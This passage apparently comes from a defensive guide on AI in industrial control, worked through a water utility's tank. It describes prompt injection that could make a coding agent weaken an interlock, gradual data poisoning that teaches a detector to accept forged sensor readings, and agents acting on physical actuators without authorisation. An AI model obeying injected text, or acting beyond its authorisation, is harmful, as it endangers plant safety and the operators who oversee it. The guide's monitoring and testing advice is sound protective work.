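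A coding agent also reads project files, comments and supplier documents, any of which could contain injected text. If an attacker used such text to make the agent weaken an interlock (logic that blocks an unsafe combination of actions), the result might look like an ordinary programming error. Tests against simulated equipment could catch a weakened interlock, whether caused by an attack or a mistake, if they include the condition the interlock guards against.

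### Whether language models should make safety decisions

CISA and its partners judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, mainly because of concerns about reliability. AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone, and language models can hallucinate plausible but false information. An operator who acts on such output could create unsafe conditions, damage equipment or stop production. The agencies also warn that auditors may not be able to trace how an AI system reached a decision, that AI may not meet safety certification standards, and that staff who rely on it may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

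They don't reject language models altogether. The same guidance lists better decision-making, automated routine tasks and improved maintenance schedules among the possible benefits.

Siemens argues for going further into engineering work. Isoketo argues that its assistant helps with the shortage of skilled automation engineers and shortens development. Rainer Brehm, a senior executive in Siemens' automation business, says that handing over repetitive tasks frees engineers for more important ones. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the shortage is a real problem for a small utility. If its only engineer has no time to correct a known fault in a control program, refusing help also carries a risk, which tests of AI accuracy don't measure.

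Siemens is mainly describing work done before a program runs, while the agencies are describing safety decisions, so the two positions overlap less than they appear to. In practice, the two kinds of work are hard to keep separate. An agent that writes an interlock has made a safety decision unless an engineer checks it, and the assistant that explained away the gauge reading came close to making one. An owner should therefore ask what would happen if an answer were wrong and nobody noticed, rather than whether the product is called an assistant or an agent.

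Newer guidance is stricter about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, NSA and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It focuses on office IT and refers readers to CISA's guidance for OT governance. Drafting code in an offline project could count as low-risk if an engineer tests the result, but loading that code onto a running PLC could not. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October 2026 NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents.

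### Rules for the connection

The assistant should have read-only access to a copy of the data, although this would not have prevented the bad advice about the gauge. CISA and its partners prefer the plant to push data out, ideally by one-way transfer, so that the AI has no standing connection into the control network. For questions such as how often a pump tripped in October, the assistant should choose from a list of approved queries and let the database do the counting. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) argues for a similar approach on grounds of accuracy, because query engines count and join records predictably. A fixed list also limits what injected text can make the assistant request.

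Least privilege means giving each agent only the access that its task requires. David C recommends that when a language model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the utility's assistant has read a contractor's note, it should be able to do no more than the contractor could, even when a senior engineer asks the question. Otherwise the contractor could use the note to make the assistant do things that only the engineer is allowed to do. This limit also reduces the harm from a model that arrived with a backdoor from poisoned training data.

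Each agent needs its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. If an agent uses an operator's login, the log will record its requests as the operator's, and an investigator won't be able to tell which ones came from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise keeping agents from writing to logs, so that a misled agent can't erase the record of what it did.

The software should label every retrieved passage with who wrote it, when, and whether anyone has confirmed it. It should take this information from the record system, because an attacker could forge a label inside the document. The operator should see the label beside the answer, with a link to the original. A label doesn't guarantee that a passage is true, since an attacker using a trusted engineer's stolen account could add a false note that would be labeled as the engineer's.

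Engineers should test AI-written code against a simulation of the equipment, including slow valves, failed sensors and interrupted sequences, and then on a spare controller before it controls the real process. CISA and its partners say that virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't need modelling. The PLCWorld failures suggest that engineers should be cautious about leaving physical effects out of a test, because the gripper program fails only when the test includes the time the gripper takes to close.

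A named person should approve any change to a control program, a setpoint, an alarm limit or an instrument's recorded status. The system's designers must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that can classify its own request as routine can avoid the check. The approver should see the exact change, the test results and the original records, since a summary written by the model that proposed the change may repeat its mistakes. The utility should keep these requests few enough for an engineer to read each one properly.

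## Limiting what a misled model can do

Some attacks will get past every check on training data, retraining and live readings. An owner can still limit the damage by restricting what the model can access and change, and by keeping safeguards that work even when the model and the operator are both wrong.

### Getting data out without letting anyone in

The easiest way to give a model data is to let its server query the historian whenever it needs to. The plant's firewall then has to accept connections from the AI server at all times. Even an attacker with no interest in the model could break into that server, perhaps through the supplier's remote login, then use the same opening to attack the historian and try to reach SCADA.

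With push-based transfer, a computer inside the plant starts every exchange. The utility's SCADA server would send the tank's four readings to the detector once a minute, and the firewall would refuse any connection in the opposite direction. CISA and its partners also recommend brokers and staging buffers. A broker is a server between the two networks that receives readings from the plant and lets the model collect them, so the plant and model never connect directly. A staging buffer holds outgoing data while software checks and logs it, which can catch passwords exported by mistake. Both are ordinary computers that an attacker can break into, so neither should have permission to log in to the plant.

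One wrong firewall rule can reopen a path into the plant. A one-way gateway, or data diode, prevents this with hardware. A common design has a light transmitter on the plant side, a receiver on the other side and no fibre leading back. The receiver can't request a lost record, so the sender numbers the records and may send each one more than once. The supplier can't use the link for remote support either. These are small drawbacks for the utility's detector because it only sends alerts, which can go to the operator's phone without crossing back into the plant.

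A one-way gateway protects the plant from the AI server, but it will still deliver forged data, such as a false level reading of 2.40 metres. It also doesn't keep the data secret. CISA and its partners warn that pooling plant data in one place can help attackers plan more precise damage. Attackers can also use recordings of normal operation to disguise an attack, and an AI server may hold months of them. The utility should send the server only the four signals the detector uses, and delete old records from it.

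### What the zero-trust guide adds

Zero trust is an approach to security that checks each request against the requester's identity and circumstances, instead of granting users or devices access because they are on the right network. Defenders plan as if an attacker were already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on April 29 with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, applies this approach to plants. It doesn't mention AI, so owners have to work out how the advice applies to a model.

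The most useful addition for AI is separate read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC. If the utility ever let a model adjust the inlet, the model's account could change only the requested inflow, not the control program or the alarm limits. Many older PLCs can't enforce such permissions, so a gateway in front of them would have to do it.

CISA also warns that separation fails when staff misconfigure virtual networks or carry files into an isolated network on a USB stick. A plant that runs its model behind a data diode may well receive new versions of the model by USB stick, which makes the stick an inbound connection that network diagrams don't show. The advice is to verify the signature on anything that arrives this way and, where possible, to open it in an isolated test environment first.

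Security controls can themselves stop a process, so the guide treats emergency access as essential. It also generally recommends signing messages over encrypting them, because an expired certificate won't halt operations if the messages are still readable. If a certificate expires at the utility, a level reading should still reach the operator's screen, with a warning, but a model's command should not reach the valve, and the PLC should go back to its own logic.

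Some practitioners doubt that older plants can follow such advice. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, who says that owners can't isolate some legacy systems without serious operational problems. CISA partly agrees and suggests that limited separation may be a better first step than cutting a system off. The objection is weaker for a new AI project, because the owner can decline to build an unsafe connection.

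### How much authority to give the model

Suppose the utility wants a second model to decide how far to open the inlet so that the tank fills when electricity is cheap. The utility could give this model any of four levels of authority.

| Authority | Speed | Cost | Worst outcome if the model is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display: the model shows a predicted level | Depends on when an operator looks | Operators do all the work | An operator overlooks a real problem |
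| Recommendation: the model suggests a setting and the operator enters it | Minutes | Staff time for every change | An operator enters a harmful setting |
| Action after approval: the operator approves and software moves the valve | Seconds after approval | Less staff time, but the software needs a write connection to the plant | An operator approves a harmful setting, or an attacker sends a different command from the one on the screen |
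| Automatic action within bounds | Seconds | Least staff time, most engineering and testing | A series of permitted commands overflows or empties the tank before anyone notices |

The largest change in security comes between recommendation and approval. As long as an operator types in the setting, the AI server can stay behind a one-way gateway, and an attacker who controls the server can't move the valve. Approval by a click needs a connection back into the plant. If the inlet setting changes four times a day, that connection saves the operator only a few minutes, which doesn't justify the risk. The connection is easier to justify for a process that needs a new setting every ten seconds, because no operator could type that fast.

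CISA and its partners advise owners to limit how much AI can control equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For models that only give advice, they suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Owners also need to decide how much an agent built on a language model may do without a person involved, and to limit its permissions.

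Limits on automatic action should be based on the physical process. Limiting each command is not enough, because small additions can still accumulate until the tank overflows. The utility could fit a restriction in the inlet pipe that limits the flow to 7.5 cubic metres a minute. With customers drawing 4.5, the level could then rise by at most (7.5 − 4.5) / 300 = 0.01 metres a minute, and an overflow would take 160 minutes instead of 80. Software can't override the restriction, but the restriction also slows refilling, so on a hot evening when customers draw more than 7.5, the tank would empty even with the inlet fully open. If the utility can't accept that risk, the PLC or another device outside the model has to enforce the limit.

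### When human approval fails

Approval protects a process only if the approver has time to think and some way to discover that the request is wrong.

An operator at the tank has at least 80 minutes to respond, but parts of a power grid or a chemical plant can reach a limit in seconds. A person can't usefully approve actions at that speed, so the protection has to be automatic. The utility also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. It should never treat silence as approval, and the PLC should keep running its ordinary logic until someone responds.

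**Too many requests.** Suppose a model sends an operator 40 requests for approval a day and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking them all would take four hours. An operator with one hour can check ten, so a harmful request has a 25% chance of getting a proper check. Harmless requests make this worse, because an operator who has approved thousands of them has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful. CISA and its partners advise owners to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. The same comparison works for approvals. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, the operator will see one about every 50 days.

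If the model and the operator's screen both take their data from SCADA, a forged level reading reaches both. The operator sees that the model's reasoning fits the readings on the screen and approves the proposed action. This check has almost no value against a forgery, however careful the operator is. The approval screen should therefore include data from a separate source, such as the float switches or the latest manual gauge reading. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration or temperature sensors, and against what they can see and hear.

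People may accept a machine's advice even when they have good information that contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed. They offer no measurements from control rooms, so an owner can't learn from the warning how often this happens or whether training helps.

The utility can measure how often its own operators approve wrong recommendations by mixing some into a simulator exercise. It will need many of them, because an operator who rejects all ten wrong recommendations might still accept as many as one in four in the long run, at 95% confidence. Operators also know they are in an exercise, so the real approval rate is probably higher.

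### An independent high-level switch

A safety instrumented system should have its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process, because a failure in any part it shares with the control system can affect both. If the utility's overflow protection used the ordinary level sensor, one false reading could cause the tank to overfill and keep the protection from acting. If it ran in the same PLC, an attacker could disable it by changing the program, as intruders did with alarm and shutdown logic in the attacks the FBI described. If it used the same inlet valve, it would fail whenever that valve stuck open.

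The utility's float switch at 3.8 metres sounds an alarm ten minutes before the tank overflows, but the operator may be an hour away, so the switch itself has to shut off the water. The utility could wire it directly to a second valve on the inlet pipe, with a spring that closes the valve when the switch cuts the valve's power. This is about the simplest safety system possible, and it contains no software.

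Suppose an attacker tampers with the level and pressure sensors so that their readings slowly fall until both indicate a level of 1.20 metres, while the water stays at 2.40 metres. The model recommends opening the inlet fully. The rule comparing level with flow raises an alert, but a falling level with balanced flows looks like a leak, and adding water is a natural response to a leak, so the operator approves the recommendation. The PLC's ordinary logic, working from the same false level, would have opened the inlet anyway.

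The true level now rises by 2 centimetres a minute. At 15 minutes, the extra float switch proposed for 2.70 metres sounds its alarm. The operator sees that two instruments agree and contradict the alarm, and concludes that the switch is faulty. At 70 minutes, the water reaches 3.8 metres and the upper switch cuts power to the second valve. If the valve takes three minutes to close, the level rises by no more than another 6 centimetres. Even if customers stopped drawing water altogether, it would rise by at most 10.5 centimetres and stay below the rim, although the level sensor, the model and the operator have all been wrong for over an hour.

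With the inlet shut, the tank will be empty in a little over four hours, so someone still has to go to the site. There is no equally simple automatic way to keep the tank from running dry, unless the site has a second water supply that a low-level switch could open. The proposed alarm at 1.20 metres leaves the operator 80 minutes, and the journey takes 60.

An independent switch can also fail unnoticed, since it may do nothing for years. If the switch sticks on average once in 50 years and the utility tests it every year, the chance that it is stuck when it is needed is about ½ × 1/50, or 1%. With monthly tests, the chance is below 0.1%. Pressing a button on the alarm panel doesn't test everything from the float to the valve, but raising the float by hand and watching the valve close does.

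Larger plants use programmable safety systems, which attackers can target too. CISA's zero-trust guide lists Trisis, malware written for safety systems, as an example of an attack on OT, and recommends separating the safety network from the control network. The guide suggests that if an owner finds an intruder on the safety network, shutting the process down may limit the harm to lost money. That is true for many factories, but at a water utility a shutdown can itself cause a dangerous loss of pressure.

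CISA and its partners say in their AI guidance that software safety thresholds can move from fixed values towards anomaly detection as an owner gains experience. This may catch subtler faults, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the last layer of protection, because an attacker can shift what an anomaly detector accepts by poisoning its training data. Poisoning that data would not change a fixed limit set by the installer, such as 3.8 metres.

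### Deciding when to leave AI operation

CISA and its partners tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems but don't propose any figures. If the utility let the second model control the inlet, it might start with these:

| Condition | Return to |
|---|---|
| No valid command from the model for three minutes | PLC control |
| The model has requested the maximum or minimum flow for 30 minutes | PLC control, and an operator reads the gauge |
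| The level and pressure readings differ by more than 10 centimetres of water for five minutes | Manual operation |
| Any float switch operates | Manual operation |

A device separate from the model should apply these rules, and monitoring may supply further reasons to use them. Repeating the model's last command is an unsafe fallback, because the tank would overflow if that command was to open the inlet fully.

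The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. PLC control works well when the model has failed and the readings are sound. But the PLC reads the same level sensor as the model, so after a sensor attack it would act on the same false readings. In that case, an operator has to set the inlet by hand and rely on the gauge. The utility should also keep a tested copy of the PLC's program and the licensed software needed to load it, because an intruder may have altered the PLC as well as the AI.

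Manual operation takes more people than owners may expect. If an operator sets the inlet to 4.5 cubic metres a minute and demand is one cubic metre higher or lower, the level moves by 20 centimetres an hour, so hourly visits would be enough. For one tank over 48 hours, that means 48 gauge readings and six eight-hour shifts. If the utility expands to 12 tanks and each visit takes 20 minutes including the drive, it needs four people on duty at all times, or 24 shifts. A mechanical float valve, like the one in a toilet cistern, could hold the level without electricity and save most of this labour.

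### How many plants could run by hand

In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* called for US policy on AI security to make plant resilience a central aim. The Washington-based coalition drew on roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It also cited a survey, reported by The IT Nerd, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

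The figure comes from the 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey by the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training. SANS (2026) presented the results on November 10. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 696 industrial security professionals took part and that another 40% did not know whether their sites could run by hand for that long. The remaining 45% presumably expected to manage for less time or not at all.

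These figures are respondents' estimates about their own sites, and the survey was sponsored by seven security vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The 40% may be the more worrying figure, because staff who had rehearsed manual operation would know the answer. Senior staff seem more optimistic. In a separate survey that Hinton describes, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) also contrasts confident security chiefs with less certain engineers.

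In 2023, 56% of organisations in the SANS survey said they had a documented and practised plan for running manually or at reduced capacity during an incident. The two results don't show a collapse in readiness, because such a plan may cover only a few hours.

Forty-eight hours is a reasonable period to plan for. In the previous year's survey of 330 professionals (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*), more than half of incidents took at least two days to put right after containment, and 19% took over a month. Not all of those sites would have needed manual operation throughout. A plant that loses only its AI can run on its PLCs indefinitely if it has kept them in working order and its engineers still know how to tune them.

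### Rehearsing the fallback

Only a third of respondents in Christopher's survey included tests or simulations of OT recovery in their continuity planning, and 16% said they never formally tested their resilience plans. Organisations that involved frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. This may be partly because better-run organisations do both, but technicians would also have to operate the valves during a real incident.

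CISA's zero-trust guide recommends reviewing incident plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year. The utility could begin by disconnecting the AI server on an ordinary weekday and checking that the PLC takes over within three minutes. In a separate exercise, it could cover the level display and have one shift run the tank from the gauge while a supervisor watches the true readings, ready to stop the exercise. It should record how long the first operator took to reach the valve, how far the level strayed from 2.40 metres and how many people the shift needed.

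One successful shift doesn't prove that the utility could manage for 48 hours, because it doesn't test handovers, tiredness or a second emergency. The exercise should include at least one change of shift, ideally at night, with the incoming operator relying only on the written log.

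## Monitoring a model in operation and responding to a suspected attack

Fallback rules and rehearsals help only if someone realises that the model can no longer be trusted, and a poisoned detector can seem to be working normally. To notice the problem, the utility has to record the model's inputs and outputs and regularly test it with attacks it should catch.

### What to record

CISA and its partners tell owners to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log each component's inputs and outputs with timestamps. For the tank detector, that means one record a minute.

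| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the detector received them | Whether they match what the PLC received |
| The error, in total and for each signal, and any alert | Which readings disagreed, and when |
| Model version and its hash | Whether the approved version was running |
| Threshold and alert window | Whether someone made the detector less sensitive without changing the model |
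| The AI's own account name | Which actions came from the AI rather than a person or another machine |
| The operator's response, with a name and a reason | Whether people ignored or misread an alert |

With these records, an investigator can feed a day's inputs back into the same version of the model. If the scores differ from those in the log by more than rounding error, someone has changed the model, the software or the log.

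A year of records is 525,600 lines, or about 100 megabytes at 200 bytes a line, so storage space gives the utility no reason to delete them after a few months. Gradual poisoning can take years, so the utility should keep the log for as long as it uses any model trained on those readings. It should copy each record immediately to a machine where the detector's server can't alter it.

The detector's log contains only the values that reached the detector, so the utility also needs the PLC's own values to discover forgery on the SCADA link. A small recorder wired to the PLC could store these values, and an engineer could compare them with the log at each site visit.

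The agencies also recommend logging network connections and access to the AI, as well as how much data each machine and account sends out. An attacker may copy the model or several weeks of recordings before trying to evade a detector, and this preparation may appear only in the network logs.

### What to watch

The agencies want owners to monitor AI for drift, anomalies and attempts at manipulation. The utility can watch several measurements, but each fails to detect some attacks.

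| Measurement | What a change may mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of each input compared with the same month last year | Sensor wear, new demand or a crude forgery | A replay of old readings, which have a normal spread |
| The detector's usual error | Drift or a process change, if it rises | Forgeries that keep the error low |
| Difference between the level sensor and the pressure sensor or gauge | A wrong sensor or forged readings | Forgery of everything in the comparison |
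| Minutes a day when the current and frozen versions disagree | Drift, or poisoning since the utility trained the frozen version | Poisoning that both versions contain |

Software can also search the log for long runs of readings that exactly repeat those from an earlier day. Real sensors are slightly noisy, so an hour that matches an earlier hour to the last decimal is almost certainly a copy. An attacker who alters the copy slightly would get past this check.

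For a predictive-maintenance model, CISA and its partners suggest using statistical process control, which routinely tests whether outputs fall outside their normal variation. Their example is checking for outliers in predicted downtime. This would catch a model that suddenly predicted 90 days of downtime for a healthy generator, but it would probably not catch one missing warning among ten generators, because months without warnings are common.

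### A control chart for small, lasting errors

A simple control chart raises an alarm when one value is far from normal, typically by three standard deviations, but gradual poisoning relies on much smaller errors. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations over time. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes the chart's main use as detecting a gradual shift in a process.

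The chart first expresses each measurement *x* in standard deviations from its normal average:

*yᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *μ₀*) / *σ₀*

It then keeps two running sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts. In the form given in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, these are:

*C⁺ᵢ* = max(0, *yᵢ* − *k* + *C⁺ᵢ₋₁*)

*C⁻ᵢ* = max(0, −*k* − *yᵢ* + *C⁻ᵢ₋₁*)

Here *μ₀* and *σ₀* are the average and standard deviation in normal operation. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, so a chart with *k* = 0.5 is tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit *h*.

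The utility could subtract the depth reported by the level sensor from the depth implied by the pressure, and chart the daily average. This difference should stay near zero all year, whereas a chart of demand would raise an alarm every summer. Suppose *μ₀* is 0, *σ₀* is 1 centimetre, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5, and an attacker makes the sensor read 5 centimetres low for five hours each night. The daily average then rises by about 1 centimetre.

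The first four daily averages are 0.9, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so the upper sum rises to 0.4, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.1. If the daily average stays near 1, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and passes 5 on the tenth day. None of those daily averages would exceed a simple three-centimetre limit.

An attacker who forges readings every other night could keep the sum from growing, because it falls by 0.5 on each day without forged readings. But gradual poisoning requires larger errors after each retraining. An error of 10 centimetres for five hours, even on alternate nights, would push the sum past 5 on the ninth day. Detection works only if *μ₀* stays fixed, because software that recalculates the normal average every month would include the attacker's error in it.

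A higher *h* gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. SAS, a statistical software company, describes choosing *h* and *k* by average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. With *h* = 5 and *k* = 0.5, independent and normally distributed data give a false alarm about once in 465 samples, or about every 15 months if each sample is a daily average. Four such charts would together give one about every four months.

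Plant data rarely meet those conditions. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, which covers a related chart, notes that published run lengths assume independent and typically normal data. Tank readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, which is one reason to chart daily averages, but even those may be related from one day to the next. The utility should therefore run the chart on several months of trusted records and raise *h* until false alarms are rare enough.

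### Why alert counts reveal so little

It might seem that a poisoned detector would give itself away by raising fewer alerts. Suppose the tank suffers one 60-minute attack a year. The detector is in alert for 80% of the attack's minutes and, after the three-reading rule, for 0.1% of normal minutes. In a year, that gives:

- 60 × 0.80 = 48 true alert-minutes
- 525,540 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alert-minutes

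Only 48 of 574 alert-minutes, or 8%, are real. Operators respond to episodes rather than minutes, and an even smaller proportion of episodes is real. If false alerts come in runs of three minutes, operators will have about 175 false episodes a year and one real one.

Suppose poisoning halves the detector's recall. True alert-minutes fall from 48 to 24, which lowers the total by about 4%, from 574 to 550. When false alerts come in runs of three, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 40, more than this drop. The drop also appears only after an attack, because in a year without one the healthy and poisoned detectors would both produce about 526 alert-minutes.

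### Replaying known attacks

To measure recall, the utility has to test the detector on attacks. It could replay 20 recorded or simulated attacks each month and count how many the detector catches within the 20- and 100-minute limits. Recall here means the share of attacks caught, whereas the calculation above counted minutes.

Unlike the set used to approve a retrained version, this one should include difficult attacks that a healthy detector sometimes misses. Suppose a healthy detector catches 80% of them, and the utility investigates whenever the count is 11 or fewer. If *p* is the true catch rate, the chance of an investigation is:

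P(*X* ≤ 11) = Σ C(20, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to 11

| True catch rate | Chance of catching 11 or fewer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 94% |

A healthy detector therefore fails about 1% of tests, and one whose recall has halved fails 94%. The test is much less likely to detect a moderate loss of recall. With 40 attacks and a limit of 26, the utility would detect a fall in recall to 60% about 79% of the time, and a healthy detector would fail about 2% of the time.

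These figures assume that the attacks are independent, so that catching one does not change the chance of catching the next. Four variations on each of five attacks would not be independent. In the extreme case, where the detector catches either all four variations of an attack or none, a healthy detector would fail the test 6% of the time and a degraded one only 68%.

An unchanged model should give the same recordings the same scores every time, so repeating them adds no independent evidence about recall. A fixed set is still useful because any changed score means that something in the software has changed. To estimate recall, the utility should draw 20 attacks at random from a larger library each month and insert them into recent normal readings.

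As in the retraining gates, replay will not detect poisoning aimed at an attack that isn't in the library, or a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of the recordings.

### Exercises on the working system

Replay tests the model, but an operator also has to receive the alert and act on it. CISA and its partners recommend regular red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. At the utility, testers could send forged readings to a second copy of the detector, connected to the real alarm system, and time how long the operator takes to go and read the gauge. They must not change any value that the PLC uses, and a supervisor should watch the true level throughout.

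The testers also have to keep their forged readings out of the historian, or mark them so that nobody trains on them.

An owner who uses AI agents as testers needs stricter limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends red teaming with such agents only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. A water utility would therefore run these tests on an isolated copy of the plant's network.

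A discussion exercise is cheaper and can cover decisions that would be dangerous to rehearse on the tank. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In a similar exercise, the utility could ask who is allowed to switch off the detector at 2 a.m. and what happens if that person doesn't answer the phone.

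### Drift, fault, process change or attack

In-Q-Tel sorts AI failures into unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error, and intentional ones, such as poisoning and backdoors. An engineer looking at a disputed reading doesn't yet know which kind of failure caused it. CISA and its partners don't explain how to tell drift from manipulation. The utility can start by looking for the evidence each cause usually leaves.

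| Cause | Readings | Timing | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in a sensor | One sensor moves slowly away from the gauge, usually in one direction | Weeks or months | Calibration removes the error |
| Sensor fault | One signal sticks, jumps or becomes noisy, and contradicts the others | Often sudden | The sensor fails a bench test |
| Process change | The gauge, sensors and physical rules agree, but the detector's error rises and stays high | Starts with new equipment or a new operating routine | A work order explains it |
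| Attack | A value changes between the sensor and the detector, or an error appears when it would hide something | May coincide with a login, a file change or a valve command | An unknown device, an altered program or a model with the wrong hash |

The most useful check is to compare one reading at each point along its path. An engineer notes the level on the hand-read gauge, the sensor's display, the PLC, the SCADA screen and the detector's log in the same minute. If the first three show 2.00 metres and the last two show 2.40, sensor wear can't be the cause. A wrong scaling factor could explain the difference, but it should also produce wrong values at other depths and show up as a change in the configuration.

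Ordinary faults are much more common than attacks, so an engineer needs fairly specific evidence before concluding that someone has interfered. Suppose faults outnumber attacks by 25 to one, and an unexplained difference between the PLC and SCADA appears in half of attacks but only one fault in 1,000. That difference is 500 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, so it changes the odds from 25 to one against an attack to 20 to one in favour. A slow change in the level reading might be equally likely in either case, and would then not change the odds. NSA's rule of thumb that slow changes suggest drift is weak for this reason.

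Sometimes engineers can't tell from the evidence whether a level sensor is worn or under attack. An attacker who controls the sensor can copy the slow error of a worn one, and every value along the path will then agree with the others but not with the gauge. An engineer who inspects the sensor may find a broken seal or an unfamiliar setting, or may find nothing.

When the utility cannot tell drift from an attack, it should record the cause as unknown and respond as if it were an attack. If there was no attack, it will have replaced a sensor and set aside some usable data unnecessarily. If it wrongly assumes drift, it may retrain the detector on readings that an attacker chose.

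### Whether explanation tools help

Explanation tools are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer, for example by ranking the inputs that contributed most. CISA and its partners encourage owners to explore these tools and to prefer, where possible, models that people can understand. They also point out that the tools are designed for AI developers, and say it is an open question whether the tools are adequate for OT.

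An autoencoder gives a simple explanation without extra software, because each signal has its own share of the error. When the attacker in the first example forced the inlet open and forged the level reading, the level contributed 51% of the error, the pressure 31%, the inflow 16% and the outflow 3%. An operator would sensibly check the level first, but the pressure reading, which ranked second, was true. The ranking shows where readings conflict, and someone still has to go to the gauge to learn which one is false.

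Explanations can help an attacker too. In a dissertation, Sánchez Collado attacked models for intrusion detection, power-quality recognition and industrial vision on realistic smart-grid testbeds. Explanations reduced the attackers' uncertainty about a model and guided their changes to its inputs. They also made poisoning more efficient and helped attackers copy a model or secretly extract data. The risk grows when explanations go to auditors and system integrators as well as plant staff, because an attacker then has more places to steal them from.

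One defence in the dissertation spreads a model's reliance over more of its inputs and removes fragile correlations. It significantly improved robustness with little extra overhead. An owner can also limit who sees the explanations. The operator's screen could show the one or two signals that conflict most, while the exact figures stay in the protected log. The utility should keep those figures off any web dashboard run by the supplier.

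The utility can measure whether naming the conflicting signals in an alert helps operators. In exercises, it could name the signals in half the alerts and leave them out of the rest, then compare how often and how quickly operators find the false reading.

### What the 2026 incident practices cover

The October 2026 practices by NIST, NSA and CISA deal mainly with a different problem, "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation. A footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so neither counts as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes the tank detector, which isn't an agent.

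The intended readers are mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In its announcement, NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices.

A plant can still borrow from these practices, especially since nobody may know at first whether an agent moved a valve because of injected text or for some other reason. They include deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, enforcing those responses automatically, setting criteria for the severity of an incident, and validating and securing monitoring systems, as the replay test does for the tank detector. Another is giving outsiders a way to report problems. At the utility, that could be a phone number for contractors, the supplier's other customers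 and neighbours who see water running down the hill.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The utility could apply the same idea to attacks and record every forged or wrong reading that only the pressure rule caught.

An older definition, which CISA used for its first AI incident exercise, comes closer to describing attacks on a plant's AI. It covered events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. SecurityWeek reported that the event also had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. A successfully poisoned detector might behave normally until the day of the attack, so the utility should start investigating on less evidence than such a disruption.

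### Responding to a suspected attack

Suppose an attacker has controlled the utility's level sensor since spring. From 12 May, the sensor reads 5 centimetres low between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., so the weekly gauge reading, taken during the day, never reveals the error. The CUSUM chart raises an alarm on 21 May, but an engineer blames wear and switches the chart off until the next calibration. Version 6 of the detector, in use since September, was trained on the false readings and tolerates an error of 11 centimetres. On 9 November, the attacker increases the error to 10 centimetres. The detector raises no alert, but the pressure rule does at 1.10 a.m.

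1. **Protect the process.** The operator drives to the site, reads 2.50 metres on the gauge against 2.40 on the screen, and sets the inlet by hand. Ten centimetres is harmless, but nobody yet knows whether the error will grow. Speed matters more than it used to. On December 3, 2026, Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported new guidance prompted by the spread of AI-driven attacks. However, cutting network connections can't always come first in a plant. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), recognises that isolation may be impossible for operational reasons, and an operator who loses SCADA may also lose sight of the tank.

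2. **Fall back.** The level sensor is suspect, so the inlet stays under manual control. The operators rely on the gauge, the pressure reading and the float switches. They should still investigate any alert from the detector, but its silence no longer tells them anything. The utility should suspend only what depends on the suspect sensor or model. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that when responders can't see how an AI reached its decisions, they may fail to grasp how far an incident extends and shut down too much.

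3. **Freeze retraining.** An engineer stops all scheduled training, the supplier's remote updates and any change to the alert threshold. The engineer also stops the automatic deletion of old logs and backups, which may hold the only record of how the attack began.

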